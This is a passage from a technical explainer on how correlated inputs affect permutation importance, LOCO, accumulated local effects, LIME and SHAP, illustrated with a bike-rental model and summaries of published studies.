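Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the main simulation and got a different result for networks. The formula gives x₁ a score of 2 × 1² × 1/12 = 0.167, since a uniform variable has a variance of 1/12. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models and the networks both gave scores close to this value, and only the forests inflated it. The networks explained 99% of the variance in new data, so they had probably learned something very close to the true straight-line rule, which also holds in the empty corners. The networks in the original simulation strayed considerably from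 the true relation in those corners. Whether a neural network inflates the scores of correlated inputs therefore depends on how it extrapolates.

Shuffling can inflate importance scores in linear regression too. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 inputs. It was the most accurate of their three models, explaining about 92% of the variance in test data. The share of land zoned for large lots had the highest importance score, about 220. Guessing the average price for every house would give a mean squared error of only about 84, so shuffling this one column made the model's predictions far worse than using no inputs at all. When they redrew the column so that its values fitted the other inputs, the score fell to 0.72. A random forest on the same data showed much less inflation.

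### Early splits and shared effects

High scores in forests also have causes other than extrapolation. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated an outcome from 12 inputs. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the rest were independent.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ to x₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
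| Coefficient | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −2 | 0 |
| Correlated group | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Since the sign doesn't affect the score, x₁ and x₅ should score the same, and x₄ should score zero. Over 500 repetitions, the forests instead gave the correlated inputs much higher scores than independent inputs with coefficients of the same size. The gap was largest when only a few randomly selected inputs were available at each split. In that case x₁ and x₂ were often left out, and the trees used x₃ or x₄ in their place.

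Strobl and colleagues identify two causes. Trees favour correlated inputs in their early splits, and shuffling an input breaks its links to both the correlated inputs and the outcome. Breaking either link can produce a positive score. They argue that only the link to the outcome is of interest, so they propose shuffling within groups of similar rows.

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, used the same design to explain the early splits. A tree's first split depends on each input's individual association with the outcome. The input x₄ has no effect, but its correlation with the outcome is 0.79 because it is correlated with three inputs that affect the outcome. The correlation is only −0.36 for x₅, which has a coefficient of −5. When each split could choose from eight inputs instead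 of one, the scores came closer to the true coefficients.

Nicodemus and colleagues, who include Strobl, question whether the higher scores are a bias. When no input had any effect, the correlated ones scored only negligibly higher than the others, so correlation alone didn't create importance. In genetics, a high score for a marker close to the causal variant can help researchers find that variant. This defence is reasonable if the score is meant to find useful predictors, but not if the reader takes it as an estimate of each input's own effect.

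The design also gives the correlated group a stronger signal. The effects of x₁, x₂ and x₃ reinforce each other, so together they contribute a variance of 135 to the outcome, compared with 54 for x₅, x₆ and x₇. Some of the extra importance therefore reflects this real difference.

### When scores fall and when they rise

Gregorutti and colleagues found that correlation lowered permutation importance scores in forests, while Strobl and colleagues, and Hooker and Mentch, found that it raised them. These results are compatible because the simulations held different things fixed.

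If two uncorrelated inputs each have a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1, each has a covariance of 1 with the outcome and a score of 2. When the correlation between the inputs rises to 0.9, Strobl's and Hooker's designs keep the coefficients at 1, so the formula still gives a score of 2. Anything above that in a forest comes from early splits or extrapolation. Gregorutti's design instead keeps each input's covariance with the outcome at 1. Because that covariance now includes part of the other input's effect, the coefficients have to fall to 0.53, and the score drops to 0.55.

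Scores tend to fall when an analyst adds another measurement of something already in the data, such as today's weight beside yesterday's. The new column adds little information, so the model divides its reliance on the existing information among more columns. Scores tend to rise when the model is a forest and the inputs have separate effects that reinforce each other, or when any flexible model extrapolates badly. Both can happen at once. In the product model above, season and month each score higher than they would in the sum model, but still only half of their joint score.

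Scores can also rise without any extrapolation error when two effects cancel out. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of −0.9, and the outcome is exactly 2.24 times their sum. The sum barely varies, so the outcome has a variance of only 1, but each input has a permutation score of 10. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) defends such high scores because both inputs do affect the prediction and someone might later control them independently. That could happen with two factory dials that operators have always turned in opposite directions, but not with month and season, because the month determines the season.

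Analysts can look for bad extrapolation by comparing the model's predictions on shuffled and real rows, as Borgonovo and colleagues did for house prices. Shuffling the zoning column produced a long tail of extreme predictions. But this check would miss bad extrapolation by the product model, which predicts 100 for a row whose season and month disagree, the same as for an ordinary cold day.

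## Conditional shuffling and refitting without an input

Ordinary shuffling breaks a column's link with the other inputs and so creates impossible rows. Conditional permutation importance avoids this by swapping values only between rows whose other inputs are similar, and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) refitting avoids it by removing the column and retraining the model. Both methods measure how much an input adds to what the other inputs already provide, which can be nothing even when the model relies heavily on that input.

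### Shuffling within cells

Strobl and colleagues illustrate the idea with hospitals. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, but the correlation disappears among patients who are similarly ill. The complication rate predicts deaths on its own, but adds little once the severity of illness is known.

To measure this in a random forest, they shuffle an input only among rows in the same cell of a grid. For each tree, the procedure is:

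1. Compute the tree's error on the rows left out of its training sample.
2. Choose which other inputs to hold fixed. Strobl and colleagues chose those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the input being scored.
3. Find every cut-off at which the tree splits one of those inputs, and apply each cut-off to the whole dataset. This divides the rows into cells.
4. Shuffle the input's values within each cell.
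5. Compute the error again and subtract the first error.

For example, if a tree splits the season column into warm and cold, shuffling can only move a July temperature to another day in the warm season. The input's score is the average over all trees.

In their simulation with 12 inputs, this brought the scores closer to the coefficients. The correlated inputs x₁ and x₂ scored about the same as the independent x₅ and x₆. The scores of x₃ and x₄ were still too high, but by much less than before. On a real dataset of 310 amino-acid sequences with 104 inputs, the changes were modest. One input rose from 11th to 7th place, passing two that were correlated with influential inputs.

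Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, fixed several problems in the original software. When choosing which inputs to hold fixed, the old version tested pairs of numerical inputs only for straight-line relations, so it missed U-shaped ones. It also relied on p-values, so in a large sample even a very weak correlation was enough for an input to be held fixed. The new version chooses the inputs separately for each tree, with a test that detects relations of any shape, and ran more than ten times faster on the amino-acid data. It still uses p-values but is less sensitive to sample size. The user sets how strong the evidence of a relation must be. At the maximum setting, the method holds nothing fixed and gives the ordinary permutation score.

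Instead of using a grid, later methods estimate the input's distribution given the other inputs and draw new values from it. These methods work for any model, not just forests. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes a test by Watson and Wright that uses knockoffs, which are artificial columns with the same correlations to the other inputs as the real column but no extra information about the outcome.

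### Where the conditional distribution is hard to estimate

A grid needs several rows in each cell, and the number of cells grows quickly with each added input. Ten inputs with one cut-off each make 1,024 cells, more than the 728 days in the bike data. Zhu and Apley point out that if the analyst makes the cells wider, shuffling can again produce rows far from the real data. If the cells are too narrow, there is little to shuffle, and an important input can score near zero just because the dataset is small. Strobl and colleagues argued in 2008 that holding too much fixed does no harm in theory, but Debeer and Strobl warn that holding every other input fixed would limit the effect of the shuffling.

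Drawing from an estimated distribution removes the need for cells, but the estimate has to be right. For example, a method that assumes normally distributed inputs could treat x and x² as unrelated and draw pairs of values that never occur.

Exact copies cause a different problem for forests. Once a tree in the bike-rental example has split on season, it gains nothing from splitting on month or date, so it may have no cut-offs for either. The grid then doesn't restrict how season is shuffled, so season gets its full ordinary score of 5,000 from that tree.

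### Refitting without the input

LOCO needs no estimate of how the inputs are distributed. The algorithm is:

1. Train the model on all the inputs and compute its error on test rows.
2. Remove one column and train a new model in the same way.
3. Compute the new model's error on the same test rows.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.
5. Put the column back and repeat with the next one.

Refitting without each input in turn requires 51 trained models for a dataset with 50 inputs, which is slow if each takes hours to train. The scores also measure an input's importance to the training algorithm and the data, not to the model the analyst started with. When the true score is small, random differences between two training runs can hide it.

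For a linear model, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the formula

LOCO score = β² × (the average squared error of the best guess of x from the other inputs).

If x has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with one other input, the second factor is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The score is then 0.19β², compared with β² if the inputs were uncorrelated.

If the model predicts as well as possible, exact conditional shuffling gives twice the LOCO score. LOCO in effect replaces x with the best guess from the other inputs. Shuffling replaces x with a random value drawn to be consistent with those inputs, and the squared distance of this value from x is on average twice as large.

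This formula casts some doubt on Strobl and colleagues' result. Given the other three inputs in its group, x₁ has 13% of its variance left, so its conditional score should be about 13% of the score for x₅, but their forests scored the two about equally. Probably the cells were wide enough that shuffling within them still changed x₁ a lot, and the trees' tendency to select correlated inputs made up some of the difference. Although the scores matched the coefficients better, exact conditional scores would not have matched them.

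### Zeros in the bike-rental model

The table gives the scores for the bike-rental model, assuming that the conditional shuffling is exact.

| Input | Conditional shuffling | Refitting without it |
|---|---|---|
| Season | 0 | 0 |
| Month | 0 | 0 |
| Date | 0 | 0 |
| Dry day | 800 | 400 |
| All three calendar columns together | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The zeros hold for any weights a, b and c. Every day whose month is in the warm half of the year also has "warm" in the season column, so shuffling season among those days changes nothing. If the analyst removes season and retrains, the algorithm puts the weight on month or date, and the predictions stay perfect. Removing two of the three calendar columns has no effect either. Removing all three leaves the model without the information needed to separate warm days from cold ones, and the squared error rises by 2,500.

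The four individual LOCO scores add up to 400, but using all the inputs lowers the error by 2,900. The calendar columns jointly account for the other 2,500. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) describes this as a general limitation of LOCO, which measures what each input contributes separately but not what the inputs contribute as a group.

The zeros are correct if the question is what an input adds to the others. A bike company that already records the date would gain nothing by paying for a season column. Debeer and Strobl compare this to choosing a new screening test that doctors would use alongside an established one, rather than on its own.

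The zeros are wrong as a measure of what the model uses. With the weights (1, 0, 0), the model gets all its calendar information from season. If a clerk entered the wrong season, the prediction would be off by 100 bikes, even though season's score is 0.

The zeros can also mislead someone choosing which inputs to keep. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) define the important inputs as those that still add something when all the others are present. They note that these inputs form the smallest sufficient set only under a uniqueness assumption. Here, dry day is sufficient together with any one of the three calendar columns, so there are three smallest sets. Deleting every column with a score of 0 would remove all three calendar columns, so the analyst should again recompute the scores after each removal.

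### How fast the scores shrink

Bladen and colleagues derived how LOCO scores fall as inputs become more correlated, and compared them with ordinary permutation scores. In their setup, each of p inputs is a mixture of p independent random sources. It consists of its own source plus Δ times each of the others, where Δ is between 0 and 1. Δ is not the correlation itself: with three inputs, Δ = 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.83. They take square roots of both scores, so the permutation score is β√(2Var(x)). For LOCO they find

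LOCO score = β(1 − Δ)√(1 + c)

Here c is the share of the removed input's coefficient that refitting adds to the coefficient of each remaining input. It is never more than 1/(p − 1), so with many inputs the LOCO score is roughly β(1 − Δ). The approximation is less accurate with only three inputs. At Δ = 0.5 it gives 0.50β, while the actual LOCO score is 0.60β.

In this setup, the permutation score rises with Δ, but only because mixing in more of the other sources increases each input's variance.

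Their formula for c is a conjecture that they checked by simulation. The LOCO formula does not depend on that conjecture, because Verdinelli and Wasserman's linear formula gives exactly the same result for this setup.

Bladen and colleagues also show that the LOCO score is proportional to the t-statistic from regression, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error.

They tested the formulas with ten values of Δ from 0 to 0.99, with 3, 6, 9 or 12 inputs, and with five sample sizes from 20 to 2,000 rows, repeating each combination 100 times. All the inputs had the same coefficient. For LOCO, they shuffled the input's column in the training data instead of deleting it, then refitted the model. The linear regression results matched the formulas almost perfectly, apart from small-sample errors that a standard correction removed.

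Random forests followed the same trends less closely. When the inputs were independent, both scores were well below the formulas. As Δ increased, the LOCO scores shrank less steeply than their formula predicts, going from below it to above it. The outcome in these tests was always a linear function of the inputs, so the tests don't show how well the formulas work for forests when the effects are curved or depend on each other.

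### Removing the effect of correlation from LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that users will take a low LOCO score to mean that the outcome doesn't depend on the input. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), they define a version that measures what the LOCO score would be if the input were independent of the others. For each row, the method holds the other inputs fixed and computes how much the prediction varies as the input takes all its possible values. For a linear model, the result is β²Var(x), whatever the correlation.

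This is half the ordinary permutation score, and it again depends on predictions for impossible rows. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge this dependence and call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain".

One way to limit the damage is to assume a simple form for the input's effect, such as a straight line whose slope can depend on the other inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman tested this on four simulated problems with 10,000 rows each, counting how often a confidence interval contained the true decorrelated score. Without the assumption, the intervals contained it in 0% to 88% of runs, depending on the problem and the type of model. With the assumption, they contained it in 85% to 98% of runs when additive models did the estimation, but in only 30% on one problem when forests did, and 0% on another when linear regression did. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that no method did well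 throughout.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) recommend a simpler method, dividing the LOCO score by the second factor in the linear formula. This gives β² for a linear model and needs no impossible rows. In other models, it removes only part of the effect of correlation. Simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found that both the plain and the divided scores shrank when two inputs had a correlation of 0.8, while the decorrelated version did not. Standard random forests also underestimated the divided score, and the error grew with the correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman reduced this error by fitting a linear regression and then training the forest on its residuals.

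Neither version can score season from real days alone. The divided score is 0/0, and the decorrelated score depends on the weights, which real days don't determine. Verdinelli and Wasserman think the sensible answer for perfect copies is that the data can't determine any one copy's importance, though they accept that this is a matter of opinion.

### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley argue that conditional scores seriously understate importance. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a coefficient of 1, an independent input x₃ has a coefficient of 0.5, and all three have a variance of 1. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, their conditional scores are 2 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.38 each, while x₃ scores 0.50 and ranks first despite having half their effect. The objection is fair if the reader wants to know how strongly each input affects the prediction. For a reader who wants to know what each input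 adds beyond the others, though, x₃ is correctly ranked first because it adds more than either x₁ or x₂.

Their alternative makes only small changes to each row. To score temperature, it divides the temperature range into intervals that each contain about the same number of days. For each day in the interval from 10 to 12°C, for example, it computes the prediction at 10°C and at 12°C, leaving the day's other inputs unchanged, and records the difference. A March day at 11°C therefore never becomes a March day at 35°C. The method averages the differences within each interval, then adds up the averages from coldest to warmest. The running totals form a curve of temperature's effect, and the variance of that curve is the importance score.

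Averaging can hide an effect that depends on another input. If a workday raises rentals at rush hour and lowers them at midday, the two effects may cancel. A second version therefore keeps the differences separate and links them into many curves, joining rows whose other inputs are similar. It then takes the variance across all the curves. In a linear model, both versions give β²Var(x), however strongly x is correlated with the other inputs.

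Zhu and Apley compared their scores with ordinary permutation and SHAP. They left out conditional methods because they consider such methods unsuitable, so their argument against conditional scores is based on the linear formula rather than these tests.

In the first test, the values of two inputs lay close to a diagonal line, and the inputs had nearly equal effects. Each of 100 neural networks was trained on a new sample of 200 rows. Relative to its average, the permutation score varied two to four times as much between networks as the new score did. The two inputs' square-root scores were 0.20 and 0.93 in the worst case for permutation, and 0.20 and 0.38 in the worst case for the new method.

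The second test had 10,000 rows and four inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₂ and x₃. By design, x₁ and x₂ were equally important and x₃ was less important. The linked-curve version gave this ranking for a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest. Permutation gave the same ranking for the neural network but ranked x₃ above x₂ for the random forest, even though the three models were about equally accurate.

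They also scored the ten inputs of a neural network trained on 17,333 hours of Capital Bikeshare data. The inputs included both the month and the quarter of the year. Every method ranked hour of the day first. The new method ranked perceived temperature above quarter, and permutation did the reverse. Nobody knows the true ranking, so this test can't show which method is better.

The new method takes little compute because it makes only two predictions per row for each input and requires no retraining. On a laptop, the linked-curve version took two or three seconds per input. Permutation with 50 shuffles took ten seconds to a minute, and SHAP took 12 to 40 minutes.

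The method works less well for the calendar columns in the bike-rental model. Season has only two values, so the smallest step is from "cold" to "warm". The method has to compare both values on every day while leaving month and date unchanged, so one of the two rows is always impossible. Season's score is 2,500a², half its ordinary permutation score. A day-of-year column would cause less trouble, because moving 12 June to 15 June leaves the month correct, and only steps across the end of a month would contradict the month column.

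## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction, unlike permutation and refitting scores. It runs the model on altered copies of a row and fits a simple linear model, called the surrogate, to the outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, and more than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). When inputs are correlated, the explanation depends heavily on how LIME generates the altered copies.

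### The algorithm for tables

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the drawing step for text and images, where it means removing words or greying out patches. The lime software package also has a version for tables. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out its default procedure:

1. Cut each numerical column into four bins that hold equal numbers of training rows. Categorical columns stay as they are.
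2. Draw 5,000 altered rows. For a numerical column, pick a bin at random and then a value inside it. For a categorical column, pick each value as often as it occurs in the training data.
3. Run the original model on every altered row.
4. Recode the altered rows as ones and zeros. An input gets 1 if it has the same category, or falls in the same bin, as in the row being explained, and 0 otherwise.
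5. Weight each altered row by its closeness to the row being explained.
6. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted ridge regression. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The weight in step 5 is exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of inputs with a 0 and ν is the kernel width. The package sets ν to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With four columns, ν is 1.5, so a row that differs in one column has a weight of 0.80 and a row that differs in all four has a weight of 0.41.

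Step 6 in the original paper instead uses the lasso to select a fixed number of inputs and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

Step 2 draws each column separately, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, two columns can be highly correlated in the training data but uncorrelated in the altered rows. The draws also cover the whole range of the data, not just values near the row's own. One in four altered copies of a July day has a temperature from the coldest quarter of the year, whatever its month column contains.

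Telling the package which columns are categorical prevents rows in which a person has two occupations or none, but the package still draws the occupation without regard to the person's other values (Patel, 2026, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*).

### A dry July day

On a dry July day, all four columns of the bike-rental model are 1 and the prediction is 240. Recoding therefore leaves the altered rows unchanged, so the model's output is a linear function of the recoded rows and the surrogate recovers the model's weights.

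| Weights (a, b, c) | Season, month, date: columns drawn separately | Season, month, date: rows drawn from real days |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 100, 0, 0 | 33, 33, 33 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 100 | 33, 33, 33 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 200, −100, 0 | 33, 33, 33 |

Dry day gets 40 in every case. The ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients from 100 to 99.9 with the default 5,000 rows and to about 97 with 200 rows.

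The coefficients add up to 140, although the prediction is only 70 above average, because each coefficient compares the day's value with the alternative, such as warm with cold, rather than with the average day.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove a general version of the result in the middle column. For any linear model, apart from sampling noise, default LIME gives each input a coefficient proportional to the model's weight on it. An input that the model ignores therefore gets a coefficient of zero, even if it is correlated with an input that the model uses.

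LIME can give credit to an input that the model uses only for other rows. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model that switches between two formulas depending on one input. For example, a bike-rental model might use temperature on workdays and humidity on holidays. LIME's altered copies of a workday include holidays, so humidity gets a coefficient even though the model didn't use it for the workday's prediction. This happens even when all the inputs are independent.

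### What impossible rows do to the surrogate

Three quarters of the altered rows in the bike-rental example are impossible, because season, month and date disagree. Weighting the rows by closeness barely helps, since the impossible ones still carry about 74% of the weight. A row with only the season changed is impossible but has a weight of 0.80, while a real cold, dry day differs in three columns and has a weight of only 0.51.

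This does no harm in a linear model, whose formula works the same way everywhere, but it matters for models that behave differently on impossible rows. The next table shows how LIME explains a warm day's prediction for each of the two-column models from the discussion of permutation importance. Those models all predict 100 on real cold days and 200 on real warm ones. The coefficient for season is listed first.

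| Model | Separate draws, default kernel width | Separate draws, very wide kernel | Real days only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 100s | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Sum: 100 + 50s + 50m | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Product: 100 + 100·s·m | 61, 61 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A model that returns 500 when s and m disagree | −27, −27 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

With the default settings, LIME assigns negative effects to both a warm season and a warm month in the last model, although the model predicts 100 more bike rentals on real warm days. The negative signs are correct for changing one column alone, since switching either one from warm to cold raises the prediction from 200 to 500, but on real days the two columns always change together.

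### Drawing rows from real days

If LIME draws only real days, the calendar columns match each other in every altered row, so the surrogate has the same problem as a model trained on duplicate columns. Ridge splits the 100 evenly across them, and the lasso usually keeps only one. LIME could therefore give the explanation "month: 100" for a model that uses only the season column.

Near-copies are easier to separate because the surrogate is fitted to the model's outputs, which contain no random noise. Suppose the season and month columns disagree on 1% of real days, equally often in each direction, and the model is 100 + 100s, where s is season. If LIME keeps this correlation, the columns disagree in about 50 of 5,000 altered rows, and ridge regression gives season a coefficient of 97 and month a coefficient of 3. With 200 altered rows, they disagree in only about two, and the ridge penalty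 pulls the coefficients to about 69 and 30. The number of altered rows therefore matters much more when LIME keeps the correlations.

### Kernel width, bins and the limit on reported inputs

The kernel width can change the sign of a coefficient, as in the last row of the table above. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect with a model trained on real wine data. They recommend fairly large widths and consider the package's default satisfactory.

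The ridge penalty also matters when the width is very small. At a width of 0.25 in the four-column example, altered rows that differ from the July day have almost no weight, so the penalty shrinks a coefficient of 100 to about 9. Published studies use very different settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 altered rows and a width of 0.1, though with a different software library. Sarpong and Commey argue that studies should report how they draw altered rows, because this choice helps define the attribution.

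Binning can make an important input disappear. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg show that a numerical input's coefficient is

model's weight × (mean of the row's own bin − average of the other bins' means).

Suppose temperatures are spread evenly between 0 and 40°C and the model predicts 50 more bikes for each extra degree. With four bins, a day at 22°C falls in a bin with a mean of 25°C, and the other bins' means average 18.3°C, so temperature gets a coefficient of about 333. With five bins, the same day falls in the middle bin. That bin's mean and the average of the other bins' means are both 20°C, so the coefficient is zero. A small change in temperature can also reverse the coefficient's sign. With four bins, the coefficient is about −333 for a day at 19°C and +333 for a day at 21°C, although the two predictions differ by only 100 bikes.

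The package reports at most ten inputs by default, and users often want fewer. For limits of six or less, it adds inputs to the surrogate one at a time, choosing the most useful one at each step. Suppose the limit is two and the bike-rental model splits its calendar weight evenly. With separate draws, LIME reports dry day at 40 and one calendar column at 33. Which calendar column it reports depends on chance in the draws, and the other two thirds of the calendar effect goes unreported. With real days, the first calendar column gets the full 100 and dry day comes second.

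### How LIME has performed in tests

Patel measured how much LIME's explanations change between runs. After removing a numerical copy of the education column, which would have split one piece of information across two columns, Patel trained a random forest to predict income from 12 census inputs and explained its predictions for 120 people. The input rankings from two LIME runs on the same person had a median correlation of 0.944, compared with 0.997 for a sampling-based version of SHAP. The top three inputs were usually the same in both runs.

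The surrogates didn't fit very well. The typical one explained about 55% of the weighted variation in the forest's outputs without binning and about 62% with it. Patel didn't vary the correlation between inputs, so the study can't show how much of the instability or poor fit comes from correlation.

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and several other methods on artificial datasets they built with adjustable correlation between inputs. They suggest that such datasets can reveal explanations getting worse when inputs are highly correlated. For one of their measures, faithfulness, they draw a new value for each input that is plausible given the others, record how much the prediction changes, and correlate these changes with the method's scores.

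LIME's faithfulness score can fall as correlation rises even when LIME describes the model just as accurately. For the bike-rental model with all its calendar weight on season, LIME returns coefficients of 100, 0, 0 and 40. If the four columns were independent, redrawing each one would change the July prediction by 50, 0, 0 and 20 on average, and LIME would have a perfect faithfulness of 1. Since the calendar columns are copies of one another, the changes are 0, 0, 0 and 20, and faithfulness falls to 0.07. LIME's coefficients match the model's weights exactly in both cases, but the low score does show that they are a poor guide to what an input adds to the others.

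Agreement between LIME and SHAP isn't strong evidence that an explanation is right. In *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), the two methods continued to rank inputs very similarly as the correlation within groups of inputs increased. If both methods ignore correlations when they fill in values, they can agree while making the same errors.

### Variants that draw realistic rows

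The surrogate's quality depends largely on the altered rows, as *ABLE* (2025) notes, and many variants of LIME generate them differently. Knab and colleagues list several that learn the distribution of the training data before generating rows. GMM-LIME fits a mixture of bell curves, ALIME uses an autoencoder (a type of neural network), and MeLIME offers a choice of generators. DLIME groups the training rows into clusters and uses real rows from the cluster nearest to the one being explained, which also removes the randomness between runs.

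Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, try to preserve causal relations between inputs. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 24-year-old. Ordinary LIME might test what the bank's model would do if this person had a PhD, which is implausible at that age. Their method, CALIME, first estimates from the data which inputs cause which others. When it changes someone's age, it also replaces their education level with the one it predicts for the new age.

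This makes the rows more plausible, but it can also make the inputs harder to separate. Real people of the same age have different levels of education, but CALIME's altered rows give each new age a single predicted level, so education changes only when age does. If predicted education rises in a straight line with age, a linear surrogate can't show which of the two the model uses.

Cinquini and Guidotti compared CALIME with LIME, DLIME and a variant that uses a generative neural network. On red wine data, CALIME reduced the average distance from an altered row to the nearest real one from 0.234 to 0.092, and raised the share of variation that the surrogate explained from 0.49 to 0.68. On banknote data, that share hardly changed (0.657 to 0.661), and DLIME and the neural-network variant both fitted worse than LIME, although Cinquini and Guidotti write that all the variants did better. CALIME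 was less stable than LIME, or about as stable, when explanations used four inputs or fewer.

They measured fit on each method's own altered rows, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Realistic rows span a smaller range of feature values, so a linear surrogate may fit them better without describing the model better. In the two-column table above, a surrogate fitted to real days matches all four models almost perfectly, yet it attributes 50 to month even when the model ignores month.

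CALIME takes about ten times as long as LIME, which needs less than a second per explanation. It also works only with continuous inputs, so it can't handle columns such as season. Most other variants are hard to compare. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the methods they surveyed, and many papers tested their variant only against standard LIME.

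## SHAP: two ways to leave an input out

SHAP explains a single prediction, as LIME does, but its scores always add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. Calculating the scores requires predictions made from only some of the inputs, but most models can't run with a column missing. The two common ways to fill in the missing columns give the same scores when inputs are independent, but can give very different scores when inputs are correlated.

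### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to share a payout among players who cooperate. It is a player's average added contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. With M players, the value for player j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player j, including the empty group. |S| is the number of players in the group, and v(S) is the payout the group would earn alone. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before j.

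Shapley values have four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payout for all the players minus the payout for none.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Dummy player: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if the payouts of two games are added together, each player's values are added too.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to models with several outputs.

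In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and v(S) is what the model is taken to predict when only the inputs in S are known. This is the model's actual prediction when all the inputs are known and its average prediction when none are. Shapley's theory doesn't determine v(S) when only some of the inputs are known, so the analyst has to choose a value function.

### Two value functions

Let x be the row being explained, f the model, and X a random row of the data. The marginal value function is

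v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

It keeps the known values x_S and takes all the other columns from a random row, whether or not they fit the known values. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

It averages the predictions over only those rows that have the same known values.

Suppose the bike-rental model puts all its calendar weight on season, and the only known input is the month, July. The marginal function takes the season from a random day, which is warm half the time, so v is 170, the same as when no inputs are known. The conditional function averages over warm days only, so v is 220.

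The marginal function creates impossible rows whenever some calendar columns are known and others are not. This happens in 12 of the 16 possible groups of inputs, and in each of the 12, half of the filled-in rows have contradictory calendar columns. The conditional function uses only real days.

Both functions define a proper game, so both sets of scores have Shapley's four properties, but the properties have different consequences. In the marginal game, month is a dummy player because the model ignores it. In the conditional game, month and season are symmetric because they carry the same information. Researchers disagree about which game is right.

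### A dry July day

The prediction for a dry July day is 240 and the average is 170, so SHAP distributes the difference of 70 among the four inputs. Suppose again that the model uses season but not month or date.

With marginal SHAP, season adds 50 to the prediction whenever it is included, because its value changes from warm half the time to always warm. Month and date add nothing.

With conditional SHAP, the first calendar column to join adds 50, since any one of them shows that the day is warm. The other two then add nothing. Each calendar column comes before the other two in a third of the orders, so each gets 16.7. Season adds 50 only to the empty group (weight 1/4) and to the group containing just dry day (weight 1/12), so the formula also gives it 16.7.

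For a linear model, marginal SHAP gives each input its weight times the difference between its value and its average. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proves this formula for independent inputs, where the two value functions agree. Marginal SHAP ignores correlation, so its formula is the same when inputs are correlated.

| Weights (a, b, c) | Marginal SHAP: season, month, date | Conditional SHAP: season, month, date | Dry day, either way |
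|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 50, 0, 0 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 20 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 50 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 20 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 20 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 100, −50, 0 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 20 |

Conditional SHAP can't distinguish these models, because they make the same predictions on every real day.

It also splits the credit for the calendar among its columns. Each calendar column ranks below dry day, although together they get two and a half times as much. With only two calendar columns, each would get 25 and rank above dry day, so adding a third that carries no new information puts dry day first. Marginal SHAP gives the same ranking when the model divides its weight evenly among the columns, but there the split comes from training.

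Averaging over many days doesn't fix the ranking, because on every real day each calendar column gets 16.7 or −16.7 and dry day gets 20 or −20. Aas and colleagues warn that several highly correlated inputs could each be left off a list of the ten most important, even though their combined value would be high enough to make the list.

Marginal SHAP has a different weakness, which is that its scores depend on the model's predictions for impossible rows. Consider again the models that have only season and month and predict 100 on real cold days and 200 on real warm ones. Let p be the prediction for a warm season with a cold month, and q the prediction for the reverse. On a warm day there are 50 bikes to distribute, and marginal SHAP gives

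season = 25 + (p − q)/4 and month = 25 − (p − q)/4.

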